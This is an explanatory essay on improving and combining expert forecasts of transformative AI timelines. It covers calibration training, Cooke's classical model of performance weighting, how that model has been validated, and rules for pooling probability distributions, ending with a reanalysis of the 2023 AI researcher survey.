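Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but does not discriminate at all. Training can improve either ability without improving the other.

Stone and Opel tested this with questions about art history. They gave some participants feedback on their calibration and taught others about the art. The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lessons improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel also describe a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, in which feedback on calibration improved the calibration of football forecasts, but feedback on discrimination improved nothing. Telling forecasters that they discriminate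 poorly gives them no information about which team will win.

The white blood cell experiment showed the same pattern. All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, but the group whose calibration improved did not improve more than the others at classification. Its members became more cautious in general, with no sign that they had learned which cells required more caution.

In their follow-up, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also measured how closely confidence followed the difficulty of the questions. If one set of questions is easier than another by ten percentage points of accuracy, average confidence should be ten points higher on the easier set. It was only about four points higher for untrained people, about three for former trainees, and six for calibration researchers. Training had lowered people's confidence without making it follow the difficulty of the questions.

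Instruction in reasoning may do more. A base rate is information about the event, so learning to look for one can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Chang and colleagues say that both improved among the Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters. Lower overconfidence was still an important part of the gain. Kelly and Mandel cite *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) as finding that lower overconfidence drove the improvement in calibration.

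If an AI researcher has no idea whether transformative AI is more likely in 2035 or 2060, a course that teaches her to widen her ranges will not change that. It would make her forecast reflect her uncertainty more accurately, which is useful to a planner. AI researchers may also resemble the people to whom Stone and Opel taught art history. They have learned a great deal about their subject but rarely receive feedback on their confidence, so their knowledge could make them overconfident.

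### Transfer to other subjects and later dates

General-knowledge questions are convenient for training because so many have known answers, but practice on them may not improve forecasts about anything else. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others.

In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training on general knowledge carries over to a technical field. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students general-knowledge questions, to be answered with ranges they were 80% confident contained the true value. They then emailed about half of the students a report on their calibration with advice on how to improve it. In this group, the share of ranges containing the true value rose from 42% to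 59% on a second general-knowledge test. On petroleum questions the share was 50%, almost the same as in the group that received no report.

Babadimas and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether the improvement carried over to petroleum questions. The trained group did better on those questions than on its first test, which suggests that about half of the improvement carried over, but comparison with the untrained group suggests that none did. Before the experiment, 72% of the untrained group had learned about calibration, against 40% of the trained group, and this could have hidden some of the benefit. Still, both tests asked for 80% ranges, and people who had just learned to widen their ranges widened them less when the questions were about their own field. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students did not recognise that the lesson applied there too.

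More encouragingly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret their football results as a sign that generic training can carry over to another subject, and the Good Judgment Project's trainees applied general principles to questions about wars, elections and economies. A panel forecasting AI would still do better to train on AI questions, and could use some of the same kind of material that organisers later use to calculate weights.

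None of these experiments compared trained and untrained people on forecasts of events several years away, let alone decades. The questions about trivia, city populations and blood cells already had answers. The football forecasts resolved within 11 weeks, and the geopolitical ones within a tournament season of about nine months. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested their trainees three months to a year after training, but this measured how long the skill lasted, and the questions were still general knowledge.

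The habit of leaving more room for error might well be useful however far ahead a forecast looks. But without a measure of how often experts' ranges for the arrival of transformative AI contain the actual date, nobody can work out how much wider those ranges should be.

Feedback from practice on AI questions can be misleading, because the outcomes often depend on the same things. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that someone who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. Suppose an expert gives each of ten AI milestones a 70% chance by 2030, and thinks that all ten will happen if computing power keeps growing and that none will if it stalls. She expects either ten successes or none, so she will look badly miscalibrated in both cases, even if 70% was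 a reasonable probability. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". A panel could reduce the problem by practising on questions that don't all depend on the same trend, but its forecasts of transformative AI would still depend on that trend.

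## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known outcomes

Calibration training is meant to improve every expert's forecasts before they are combined. Performance weighting involves no training and gives more influence to experts who did better on seed questions, whose outcomes are known. The best-known version is Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s.

Most panels include experts whose stated ranges deserve little trust. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 classical-model studies were statistically accurate. An equal-weighted average gives most of the weight to the other experts, but it can still be a good forecast because some of their errors cancel out. The case for unequal weights therefore depends on whether they improve on the simple average enough to justify the work of writing and scoring seed questions.

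### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% values, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the truth falls into the bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N questions, the analyst counts the true values in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The analyst then measures the gap between s and p by relative entropy:

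I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing. The total is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how this becomes a score. If a calibrated expert answers many independent questions, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts in four bins stray from expectation by chance. An expert's calibration score is the p-value of their result under this distribution, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

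Suppose Ana answers ten seed questions. Her 90% ranges contain eight of the true values, and her bin counts are (1, 4, 4, 1). Her relative entropy is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so her calibration score is 0.83.

Ben's ranges contain only two of the true values, and his counts are (4, 1, 1, 4). His relative entropy is 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) = 1.664 − 0.301, or about 1.363. Multiplying by 20 gives 27.3. A chi-square variable exceeds that value about five times in a million, so his calibration score is 0.000005.

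Ana's score is the highest possible on ten questions. A perfect score is impossible because ten true values cannot be divided into shares of exactly 5% and 45%. An expert whose ranges contained nine of the ten, the number a calibrated expert would expect, could score at most 0.68.

The calibration score penalizes overconfidence less than Ben's result suggests. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why the expert in the earlier example captured only six of ten true values in her 90% ranges. Yet with bin counts of (2, 3, 3, 2), she still scores 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold that statisticians commonly use to reject a hypothesis. The score checks four bins at once, which makes it less sensitive to overconfidence than a simple count of hits and misses. Her score would fall to 0.008 if all four of the values she missed were above her ranges, or to 0.006 if she kept the original proportions in each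 bin over 20 questions instead of ten.

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into moderate differences between experts' scores. They describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one expert's medians exactly matched the true values on four of them. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin, and the four exact matches unbalanced the counts. They also found that with ten questions, the distribution of the test statistic is quite far from a chi-square distribution. They recommend treating scores above 0.05 or so as good and not ranking experts within that group. The classical model, however, gives different weights to scores of 0.39 and 0.83.

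### The information score

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, so the classical model also measures sharpness, which it calls information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's 5% and 95% values, plus the true value if it is a seed question, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over this range. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that her four bins occupy, her score on the question is:

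0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 has a 90% range half as wide and scores about twice as much, 1.14. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets 1.15 even though her range is 60 points wide, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

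An expert's information score also depends on who else is on the panel. If one member of a panel on transformative AI gave the year 3000 as her 95% value, the range used to score everyone would stretch by centuries, and colleagues with much earlier dates would all get higher information scores.

### From scores to weights

The analyst weights each expert by multiplying her calibration score by her average information score, but gives her zero weight if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

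Suppose Ben's information score is 2 and Ana's is 1. Ana's product is 0.83 and Ben's is about 0.00001, so without a cut-off Ana would get 99.999% of the weight and Ben 0.001%. Ben would then need an information score about 160,000 times Ana's to match her weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, he would get nothing. Hanea and Nane looked at 322 experts from studies before 2006 and found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, so the highest was only about 15 times the lowest.

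Ben is not an extreme case. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean). Information scores therefore affect the weights mainly among experts with similar calibration scores.

With the cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe. Analysts usually choose its level by trying different values. For each one, they score the combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and they keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information.

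This procedure often gives most of the panel zero weight. Analysts can use "global" weights, which are the same for every question, or "item" weights, which give an expert more influence on questions where her distribution is more concentrated. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the forecast with item weights was one expert's forecast, which might surprise a planner who wanted the panel's view. Hanea and Nane defend the practice by arguing that experts with zero weight have usually contributed nothing that other experts did not, and that their answers still help to set the range for each question.

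Relying on the best expert is risky if even that expert performs poorly. In a study of grants meant to enrol children in health insurance in Nebraska, performance weighting gave all the weight to one of four experts, whose calibration score was 0.03. Her combined score was 0.05, while the equal-weighted average of the four scored 0.26. Hanea and Nane say experience suggests that equal weighting is a much better choice when every expert is badly calibrated.

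### Which seed questions, and how many

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the same field. In their example, a panel meets in November 2019 to forecast what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The World Health Organization is due to publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 a month later, so the organisers ask the experts to estimate those as well. If there are no such questions, organisers can use predictions from a neighbouring field, past results from the same field that the experts have not seen or, as a last resort, past results from a neighbouring field.

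Seed questions should also have the same format as the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. Good seed questions also require experts to combine several uncertainties, as the questions of interest do, rather than recall a fact.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 if the panel meets for a day or more and has no more than 35 questions of interest. They concede that these numbers come from experience and not from research on how quickly experts tire. More seed questions would make the scores more reliable but leave the experts less time for the forecast itself.

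Finding suitable questions is slow. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) say in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that it requires deep knowledge of the subject, preferably from a specialist on the organising team. They consider a shortage of qualified analysts an even bigger obstacle. They also advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is largely how the AI Impacts surveys work.

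### Results on the questions that set the weights

The easiest test of a weighted forecast is to score it on the same seed questions that determined the weights. On this test, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, all but Nebraska. The geometric mean of the ratio of the performance-weighted combined score to the equal-weighted one was 3.4 with global weights and 3.9 with item weights.

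Choosing the weights after seeing the answers gives an analyst a large advantage, so this result is weak evidence about how performance weighting would do on new questions. The method would hardly be worth using if it failed such an easy test, but a method that merely favoured lucky experts might also pass.

Equal weighting can also do well on this kind of test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of individual experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. They also scored combined forecasts from 74 studies. A third of these forecasts used equal weights, and fewer than 7% of all the combined forecasts scored below 0.05. Among the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weighting was clearly better calibrated in 51% and equal weighting in 8%. In the remaining 41%, the scores were too close to separate. Performance weighting had a more consistent advantage in information,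 where it did better in the vast majority of studies.

### How close the medians come to the truth

Many users want a single best estimate as well as a range. The classical model does not score experts on how close their medians are to the truth, so checking the medians is a partly separate test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, checked the medians in 49 studies, and revised the results for the journal version a year later. Their baseline takes each expert's median as a best guess and averages the guesses equally, as an organiser without seed questions might do.

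The table gives the baseline's typical error divided by each method's typical error, so higher numbers are better for the method.

| Method | 2019 working paper | 2020 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 1.43 | Not given as a ratio |
| Median of the equal-weighted distribution | 1.29 | 1.46 |

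Cooke and colleagues describe these ratios as improvements of 58%, 43% and 29% in the working paper, and of 65% and 46% in the journal version. These percentages measure how much larger the baseline's error is than the method's. If the baseline's error is 1.65 times the method's, switching to the method reduces the error by 39%, not 65%. The journal's other ratio, 1.46, corresponds to a reduction of 32%.

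Most of this gain comes from averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, which reduces the error by 32%. Replacing the equal weights with performance weights reduces the remaining error by about 12% in the journal version, or 18% in the working paper. Of the 569 forecasts in the journal version for which a percentage error could be calculated, the performance-weighted median came within 10% of the truth in 94 cases and the equal-weighted median in 81.

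One question from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why the baseline does so badly. The agency asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the two combined distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average of medians but have little effect on the median of a combined distribution. This problem seems to be general. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. His simulations show that averages of such forecasts may not converge as more are added.

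The comparison of medians also uses the seed questions that set the weights. The resulting bias is probably smaller than in the previous test, because the weights do not depend directly on closeness to the truth, but it may explain part of the remaining 12%.

### Testing the weights on other questions

A fair test of performance weighting would use the answers to the questions of interest, but those answers are usually unavailable, which is why organisers consult experts. Researchers instead calculate weights from some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, and test the combined forecast on the rest.

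According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the classical model performs on questions that were not used to set its weights. In 2008 he took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the weighted forecast on the removed question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do better in at least nine studies about 21% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of an advantage. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found performance weighting significantly better across 28 studies, but a year later, with 40 studies, they found no significant difference.

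Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads on every toss and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have done equally well, and their combined forecast is 50% heads. If one of the tails is removed to use as a test, the remaining results are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's, so the first expert gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined forecast becomes 68% heads, which gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. Over ten such tests, the weighted forecast gives the results only about a hundredth of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would.

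Most of the hundredfold penalty comes from the bias in the test's design, but part of it comes from weights that reflect chance differences between equally good experts. On fresh tosses of a fair coin, a forecast that had swung to 68% or 32% would favor the correct side about half the time, and it would typically assign ten results about half the probability that a constant 50% forecast would.

Colson and Cooke calculate weights from 80% of the seed questions and test them on the other 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they average the results over all 45. The table gives the share of comparisons that performance weighting won in this and other tests.

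| Test | What the researchers compared | Won by performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, removing one question at a time | 14 studies | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, using each half of the questions to predict the other | 26 comparisons from 13 studies | 20 (77%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% to set the weights and 20% to test | 33 studies | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues, same method | 49 studies | 42 (86%) |

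The 49 studies in the last row extend the 33 in the row above, so the two results are not independent. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins out of 49 would be about two in ten million. Hanea and colleagues cite another count, in which performance weighting won in 54 of 73 studies. They also note that most of the people validating the method are its advocates. Clemen's test and Lin and Cheng's second test were less favourable, though Colson and Cooke say that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those of the standard software.

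Cooke and colleagues compare the two methods by the product of their calibration and information scores. Performance weighting won on this measure because its distributions were much more concentrated. In the 33 studies, its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, which corresponds to 90% ranges roughly half as wide. Its calibration was somewhat worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the test questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. With only two or three test questions, a perfectly calibrated forecast would average about 0.55, so equal weighting was about as well calibrated as the test could show.

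Whether a narrower range is worth some loss of reliability depends on the user. Suppose equal weighting put the arrival of transformative AI between 2030 and 2090, and performance weighting put it between 2035 and 2065. The narrower range would be more useful to an investor choosing between projects if it were nearly as reliable. A government preparing for an early surprise might prefer the wider range, because it includes the years from 2030 to 2035, which the government most needs to consider. The classical model multiplies the calibration and information scores, but users need not weigh the two that way.

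The advantage of performance weighting also varies widely between panels. Over the 49 studies, its combined score was on average 1.6 times that of equal weighting. The ratio was 2.1 on panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 on the others. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights, but lower on the test questions, however many seed questions Colson and Cooke used.

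Weights based on a small number of questions can be very unstable. Cooke and colleagues examined a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Leaving out a different three questions could therefore replace one expert's forecast with another's. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of cross-validation supports the method in general, but not any one panel's particular weights.

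### Whether differences between experts last

The main objection to performance weighting is that a good score may not reflect lasting skill. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to serve as a basis for weights. Bolger and Rowe recommend that experts instead agree on a forecast through discussion, and they call for more experiments. They also question whether tests on seed questions can replace checking weighted forecasts against the eventual answers to the questions of interest.

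Hanea and colleagues share the last concern, but they reject consensus as a goal because it can encourage groupthink and make a result harder to reproduce. They argue that imperfect validation is better than none. They also argue that only past performance justifies weighting experts unequally, because organisers cannot reliably identify the best forecasters from citation counts or from experts' ratings of one another or themselves.

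Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts' scores differ by more than chance. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to every seed question among the members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If differences in the original scores came only from distraction, fatigue or luck, the original panel's scores should resemble those of the shuffled panels.

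The original panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies. Chance alone would produce two or three such results. The worst experts stood out even more than the best, with scores lower than shuffling could easily reproduce. Still, Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences between experts, in which case performance weights would only add noise.

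This is good evidence that experts are not interchangeable. It does not show that performance weighting is better than equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to identify the best ones, and badly estimated weights can do more harm than ignoring the differences. The shuffling test also uses only the seed questions, so it cannot show that the experts who did best on them would also do best on other questions. The 42 wins out of 49 are stronger evidence for weighting because the test questions were different from the ones used to set the weights, although they came from the same set and the experts answered them in the same study.

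### Weights based on past Brier scores

Forecasting tournaments measure skill differently, by each forecaster's average Brier score over many questions, usually about whether an event will happen by a certain date. The organisers can then form a team of the best forecasters or give their forecasts more weight. The Good Judgment Project, for example, selected its superforecasters from a pool of more than 3,000 people.

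A question about AI could suit either method. Experts would answer "Will an AI system pass this test by the end of 2027?" with a probability, which can be given a Brier score. They would answer "In what month will an AI system first pass this test?" with three quantiles, which can be scored with the classical model. Cooke does not score the distance between an expert's estimate and the truth, partly because a study may include quantities in different units, such as bacteria and micrograms, and errors in different units can't be sensibly added. Brier scores avoid this problem because probabilities have no units.

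Cooke has a different objection to adding up Brier scores. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. On Brier's original scale, she scores 0.5 on every toss, whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so we can't tell from her average whether 50% was a good forecast. The calibration score avoids this problem by comparing the expected shares of heads and tails with the observed shares over the whole set of tosses.

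The objection is sound for an expert judged alone, but it is weaker when several experts answer the same questions. Someone who gave heads 90% on every toss would have an average score of 0.02 if the coin always landed heads, and 0.82 if it landed heads half the time. In either case, comparing her score with the first expert's would show which of them to trust. The comparison is unreliable if forecasters choose their own questions, because a good average may then reflect easy questions.

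Hanea and colleagues tried both selecting and weighting forecasters in the US intelligence tournament where they tested the IDEA protocol. From the third year, they put the forecasters with the best Brier scores from the previous year in one group, without telling them that it was special. The group was the same size as the others, typically about ten people. Its average Brier score was better than the other groups' in both years, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2013–14 they also applied classical-model weights within this group. The weights improved its score slightly, but this difference was not significant either, and it was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Weighting may add little once organisers have selected good forecasters.

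Hanea and colleagues also used the tournament to check whether confident forecasters deserve more weight. They measured confidence by the width of the interval between the lower and upper bounds that participants gave around each probability. Among the 53 people who had answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower intervals were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. An organiser who gave more weight to the most confident experts, without scoring them on questions with known answers, would have no reason to expect a better forecast.

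## Combining many distributions over dates into one

After setting the experts' weights, an organiser can average either the probabilities they give for each year or the years they give for each probability. When experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, the two results can be decades apart. The organiser also needs a full probability distribution from each expert, but most experts state only three points on it.

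### From three points to a curve

Before fitting curves to the 2023 survey answers, Grace and colleagues removed the unusable ones, roughly 1,350 of 17,793. In 555 of these, the probability of reaching a milestone fell in later years, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. In another 117, the three probabilities added to 100%, so the respondents had probably read them as shares of a whole.

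They then fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining answer. Its density at t years after the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. The fitting program searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three points, where pᵢ is the stated probability and F(tᵢ) is the curve's probability for the same year.

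The choice of curve matters most outside the range of dates for which the expert gave probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 90% chance within 66. A gamma curve with k = 1 fits both points, and so does a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The gamma curve gives a 16% chance of arrival within five years, and the lognormal gives 7%. The chance that arrival takes more than 200 years is 0.1% on the gamma curve and 0.7% on the lognormal. If the expert also said when the chance reaches 10%, the analyst could tell which curve is closer to her view of the early years, but the probability of a very long wait would still depend on the analyst's choice of curve.

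Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits a respondent's three stated points poorly, it tends to match two of them closely and badly miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

He blames the squared-error rule, which penalises a ten-point error equally at 90% and at 50%. He recommends minimising the log loss instead, which is the sum over the three points of −[pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]. Relative to a perfect fit, moving from 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much log loss as an equal move up from 50%. He also tried "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points exactly. Their algorithm is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

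Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. A bad fit matters more in a small panel. If performance weighting gives all the weight to one or two experts, a bad fit to one of their forecasts directly affects the result.

### Four rules for combining curves

Let Fᵢ(t) be expert i's probability that the event has happened by year t, and let wᵢ be her weight, with the weights summing to 1.

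The **linear pool** averages probabilities year by year:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

AI Impacts averages the experts' probabilities for each date with equal weights, and Cooke's classical model averages them with performance weights. Averaging makes sense if one expert has the right view of how AI will develop and each expert's weight is the probability that theirs is the right one. It keeps one expert's early warning in the pooled forecast. If an expert with a quarter of the weight gives a 40% chance by 2030, the pooled chance is at least 10%.

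**Quantile averaging** averages years instead. If Qᵢ(p) is the year by which expert i gives probability p, then:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Averaging works well when experts are all estimating the same thing with independent errors, some too early and some too late, because the errors cancel.

Cooke and colleagues call quantile averaging "a very common and rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. The linear pool spreads probability over both experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues say disagreements like this are not uncommon in practice.

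Their criticism is convincing when experts hold incompatible views, but the linear pool can also go wrong. Its variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. If every expert's range is already wide enough, the pool's range will be too wide. Since most experts are overconfident, the extra width usually helps, but successful calibration training would reduce the need for it. An organiser who trains experts and then pools their probabilities linearly may therefore correct for overconfidence twice.

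The **median of the distributions** takes the middle value of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) for each year. Adamczewski likes it because taking the middle year for each probability gives the same curve. This holds exactly for an odd number of experts with continuous, rising curves, and approximately in a large survey. The median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are, which helps if they are careless answers but loses information if those experts have good reasons for them.

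The **geometric mean of odds** works with the odds, Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)), and averages their logarithms:

ln O(t) = w₁ ln O₁(t) + w₂ ln O₂(t) + … + wₙ ln Oₙ(t)

The geometric mean of odds gives confident experts more influence than a plain average does, whether or not their confidence is justified. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give an event 1% and 10%. The plain average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the plain average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean also handles shared evidence well, because if a new result leads every expert to double their odds, the combined odds double too. But if one expert gives exactly 0%, the combined forecast is 0% whatever the others think.

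That made the rule unusable on the AI Impacts data, where, for nearly every year, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme values, but the result depended heavily on the cap. With all probabilities limited to between about 10% and 90%, the rule roughly reproduced the plain average. He considers this a very severe cap for a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

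### Two experts who disagree

Suppose two experts give lognormal distributions for the wait until transformative AI, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. If their medians are 5 and 60 years, their 90% ranges are about 2 to 11 years and 26 to 137 years.

| Rule | Median, equal weights | Median, 0.9 on the early expert | Median, 0.9 on the late expert | Chance within 10 years, equal weights |
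|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17 years | 5.4 years | 56 years | 46% |
| Quantile averaging | 32.5 years | 10.5 years | 54.5 years | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17 years | 7.3 years | 41 years | 4% |

(With only two experts, the median of the distributions is not a separate rule. The middle of two probabilities is their average, and so is the middle of two years.)

With equal weights, the linear pool reaches 50% after 17 years because the early expert is almost certain that transformative AI will arrive by then and the late expert is almost certain that it will not. The pool gives only a 5% chance of arrival in the 15-year gap between the end of the early expert's range and the start of the late expert's, even though its median falls in that gap. A planner who saw only "17 years" would prepare for a period that both experts consider unlikely. The geometric mean of odds has the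 same median but puts 83% of its probability in the gap.

The last column matters more when preparing for early arrival. The early expert gives a 92% chance within ten years and the late expert gives almost none. The linear pool keeps half of the early expert's figure, while the other two rules reduce it to nearly zero.

The weights have just as large an effect. Moving a weight of 0.9 from one expert to the other shifts the linear pool's median by about 50 years. Even a small change near equal weights matters, since raising the early expert's weight from 0.45 to 0.55 brings the median forward from 31 years to 10. If the two experts' medians had been 18 and 22 years, no weights could have moved the pool's median by more than four years, because it always lies between the lowest and highest expert medians.

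Weights therefore matter most when experts disagree most, and AI researchers disagree widely. Weights can also be unstable. On the ice-sheet panel, dropping three seed questions could move an expert's weight from zero to 100%. In the example above, a swing of that size would change the forecast from 5 years to 60.

### "Never" and other conditions

Some respondents answer "never" when asked for a year. Grace and colleagues kept these answers by converting them to numbers. In 2022 they used the latest year any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they used 100 million years.

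The linear pool works well with either choice. Someone who considers the event impossible contributes 0% to the average for every relevant year, so if one respondent in ten holds this view, the pool levels off at 90% or lower. In the median, "never" counts as one more late answer. But an average of years becomes meaningless. When respondents in the 2023 data were asked when the automation of all occupations would reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers would be enough to produce such a mean.

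Fitting a curve is harder when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. Suppose she gives a 10% chance within 16 years and a 50% chance within 76, but answers "never" when asked when the chance will reach 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points approaches 100% within several centuries. The squared-error rule counts this as an error of only (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, even though the curve omits the substantial chance she gives to the event never happening.

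Organisers can avoid the problem by asking how likely the event is ever to happen and, separately, when it will happen if it does. If π is the answer to the first question and G(t) is the distribution from the second, the unconditional forecast is F(t) = π · G(t). Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will ever arrive and, if it does, a median wait of 20 years. Her unconditional forecast reaches 50% only when G(t) reaches 62.5%, which takes about 28 years on the k = 1 gamma curve used earlier. If π were below 50%, she would have no unconditional median, but her conditional median would still be 20 years.

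Asking forecasters to assume arrival by a certain date can make an even larger difference. Someone who gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2050 and 50% by 2100 has an unconditional median of 2100. If the organiser asks her to assume arrival by 2100, her median becomes 2050. A headline that omits this assumption could make her look 50 years more optimistic than she is.

The surveys' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is conditional too, because the question assumes that science continues without disruption. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI by 2047 should lower the published probability of HLMI by that year from 50% to 45%.

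### A reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 results with different choices at each step. He changed the curves, replaced the mean of the probabilities with the median, and merged the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour). He gave the two questions equal weight, although more people had answered the one about tasks.

| Combined forecast | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
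|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun with the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The 80% date is as late as 2843 because the linear pool is an average, which cannot approach 100% until the curves of the minority with very late dates rise too.

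Most of the change in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from merging the questions. When he analysed the questions separately with his preferred settings, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones.

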